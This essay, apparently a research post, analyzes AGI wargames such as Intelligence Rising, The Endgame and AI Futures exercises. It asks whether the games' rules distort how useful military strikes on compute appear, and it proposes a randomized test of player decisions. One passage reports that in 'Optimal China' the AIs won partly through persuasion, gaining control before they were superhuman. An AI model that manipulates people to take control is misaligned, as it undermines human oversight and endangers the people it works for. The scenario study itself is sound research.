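No published exercise is known to have treated total destruction as the automatic result of a strike. After China's attack, Alphabet kept a point of AI talent and could still try for AGI. If research used the same dice as other actions and needed one success, the company had a 1 in 3 chance, so the attack hadn't made China safe. In "Optimal China", the missiles removed much, but not all, of the world's compute. The player describes the data centers as destroyed, which may or may not mean that all their chips were ruined.

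The evidence also doesn't establish that any game prohibited rebuilding. Teams in Intelligence Rising can spend their budgets on new researchers or on strengthening their other powers. New chips continued to matter after the missile strike in "Optimal China", so its facilitators hadn't assumed that the stock of chips would stay reduced forever.

Timing is harder to get right because a turn in Intelligence Rising covers two years. A three-month delay is too short to represent except as a change in a score, and the facilitator has to treat a 21-month delay as roughly one lost turn or find some other penalty. Neither choice is necessarily biased, but either could mislead a player about how long the damage lasts.

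The Endgame could have made strikes look less useful than they would really be. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* asks whether a player could simply declare new fabs in the Texas desert. The game had no rule for this. If the game master had agreed and the plants had opened in the next round, players would have concluded that bombing fabs was almost pointless.

In the delay model, compute centralization could nearly cancel the effect of a large attack, so leaving it out would make strikes look much better than they are. Players of Intelligence Rising could nationalize companies, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that facilitators differed in how they resolved such moves. No account describes a government nationalizing companies in response to a strike, or a facilitator refusing to allow it. The modeler stresses that sabotage "isn't a one-turn game", and an attacker who has never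 seen how a victim responds could also easily overlook this option.

### Games that end before the consequences

Of the problems on this list, only the game ending before the other side could retaliate definitely recurred. Many late attacks in Intelligence Rising left the other side little or no time to respond. Players who know the last round is coming may also care less about what happens after it, but the published record doesn't show how many attacked for that reason.

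The Alphabet game had time for retaliation, and the attacker won anyway. This may have made the attack look even better than if the game had stopped early. Under the rules in the introductory slides, a team can win if one of its powers stays at least three points above the next highest for a full turn. Damaging a rival can therefore help a team win without making its own country better off. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero, but the game went on after the use of strategic nuclear weapons.

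One American player disliked that the game could end only with one side winning or everybody losing. Near the end, this player helped Alphabet gamble on AGI because it seemed better than letting China win, and was disturbed by how easy the decision was. The player wanted a version that everyone could win together. That would give a trailing team a goal besides stopping the leader.

AI Futures games have a different problem with time, because a session can end before a rival recovers from an attack. Half-hour turns in a four-hour session allow at most eight turns, which cover eight to 24 months of simulated time. In the worked example, a combined attack on data centers and fabs delays a rival by 25 months, so players would experience a temporary delay as a permanent one. This follows from the length of the session, but no published game is known to have ended that way.

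### Why a strike might still be a sound move

"Optimal China" began about nine months before superintelligence. In the worked example, destroying 90 percent of a rival's data centers at that point gains a little less than four months. That would matter little if superintelligence were a decade away, but here it increases the remaining time by about 40 percent. The delay could be valuable to a government that expects disaster but thinks it could use the time to negotiate a treaty or fix a dangerous AI, so ordering the attack isn't necessarily a mistake caused by generous rules.

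The missile strike didn't clearly succeed either, since the AIs still won. They did so partly through persuasion, which can apparently give AIs control in these games before they are superhuman at it. Players who watched this may have concluded that destroying chips doesn't help much once everyone important has an AI adviser.

The rules could even make strikes look too weak. Adler describes an AI Futures exercise in which AI abilities were to advance at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. If the facilitator kept to that schedule after an attack on compute, the attack would not set back the victim's AI capabilities. The shares of compute reported for "Optimal China" show that its facilitators tracked at least some effects of losing chips, but the account doesn't explain whether the loss slowed AI progress.

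RAND's format may also understate interest in strikes. Predd and colleagues write that participants in Two Moonshots discussed courses of action that their imaginary staffs had already prepared. If those were limited to investment, export controls and diplomacy, anyone who wanted to bomb a Chinese data center would have had to raise it unprompted in a two-hour exercise, perhaps in front of colleagues. The published key takeaways don't list the options, so nobody outside the project can tell whether they included strikes. Participants can still propose ideas that aren't on a prepared list, though, and in the Robot Insurgency runs they came up with ones as extreme as electromagnetic pulse weapons.

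Military planners also give real leaders a list of options, which may include strikes that a RAND facilitator would leave out. If so, a short seminar without a strike option would be less realistic than an open-ended game in which players can order a strike.

### What players and designers want changed

A common complaint is that rulings are rushed. One person who had played both The Endgame and an AI Futures exercise wanted to trust that the simulation would respond accurately to creative strategies, but both games seemed limited by the game master's time to make "quick ad-hoc calls". The player thought the two were about equally instructive, even though The Endgame took 1.5 hours and the AI Futures exercise took more than six, so a longer session evidently doesn't solve the problem by itself.

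The game designer plans a successor to The Endgame that would count resources, so players could see what a strike had destroyed and what the victim could rebuild. Someone would have to choose the numbers, and they could be as wrong as a facilitator's guess, but players could check them and object.

Most of the current rules are difficult to check from public information. When the AI Futures Project looked for a developer in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, one interested reader asked for a description of the exercise and found "precious little mechanical information" in the public summary. Others have asked the project to publish its rules. A reader who wanted to give feedback on Intelligence Rising was told that many rules were still under development and known only to the developers.

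There may be good reasons not to publish everything, since a player who has read the facilitator's notes could exploit them, and secret information is part of the game. Waiting until after each session to publish how the facilitator resolved attacks would avoid most of these problems.

One of the people who asked for the AI 2027 exercise's rules also wanted the team to add the loss of Taiwan to its compute forecast. If American companies lost their main source of new chips, China might end up with roughly as much compute as the United States. Neither country's leading AI project could then pause without risking falling behind, even if it discovered that its AI was dangerous. A player worried about safety would therefore have a reason not to attack fabs beyond the loss of the chips themselves.

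The forum post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* compared scenarios in which Taiwan's chip industry is destroyed in March 2026 and in November 2026. It assumed that world compute production grows 2.25-fold a year and the share used for AI grows 1.5-fold, so compute for AI grows almost 3.4-fold. Those dates have passed, but a facilitator could use the same method with current figures to prepare a ruling on Taiwan before the game, instead of inventing one during it.

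### A controlled comparison

No published AGI exercise tests how much the assumed effects of a strike influence the decision to order one. The CSIS wargame on nuclear weapons shows that researchers can vary a scenario's conditions between runs. A test for strikes on compute could be simpler, because it needs to vary only two numbers.

Every group would get the same briefing, set nine months before a rival is expected to reach superintelligence. Staff would present the same options, including a treaty, sabotage and a missile strike. The description of the strike would list the same targets, expected deaths and likely retaliation in every run. The only differences between runs would be the strike's chance of success and how long a successful strike would delay the rival. A failed strike would cause no delay.

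| Version | Stated chance of success | Stated delay | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 percent | 3 months | 0.9 months |
| B | 90 percent | 3 months | 2.7 months |
| C | 30 percent | 24 months | 7.2 months |
| D | 90 percent | 24 months | 21.6 months |

The researchers would assign versions to groups at random. Each player would vote privately before the discussion, and the group would then decide together. The session would stop there, before dice or differences between facilitators' rulings could affect the result. Facilitators would still have to present the options from a script to avoid encouraging one group more than another.

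Players who cared mainly about average delay would choose the strike more often in version C than in version B. If players instead chose it more often in version B, they would be giving more weight to whether the attack works than to how much delay it causes. A facilitator's habit of letting attacks succeed would then seriously bias the results.

A fifth version would leave out both the success rate and the delay, as many exercises presumably do now. After voting, players would write down what they had assumed for each. If their assumptions were close to version D, omitting the numbers would be making strikes look easier than the delay estimates justify. If they were close to version A, the criticism would be wrong, at least for those players.

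Each group's decision should count as one result, because its members influence each other. Running each of the first four versions 12 times would give 48 sessions, with 24 at each success rate and 24 at each delay. That would give roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the share of groups choosing a strike from 20 to 60 percent. Detecting a rise from 20 to 40 percent would take more than 160 sessions. The private votes would add some information, but people from the same office may think alike.

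The smaller test is feasible. Girven reported that RAND ran its first 52 exercises in about a year, and Smith and colleagues say RAND plans to look for trends once it has enough runs of a single scenario. The online game that the AI Futures Project wants to build could be much cheaper per session, with language models playing some roles, but researchers would learn more from it about the public than about officials.

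If the stated numbers strongly affected groups' choices, facilitators would know which figures they need to get right. This would not prove that earlier games were misleading, because most of them have no record of what players believed about success or delay. If groups chose the strike equally often in versions A and D, generous assumptions about its effects would be a poor explanation, and designers should look at other influences, such as the rules for winning. The person who played China in the Alphabet game had considered invading the United States "as a fantasy" beforehand, and an estimate of delay might not have changed that.
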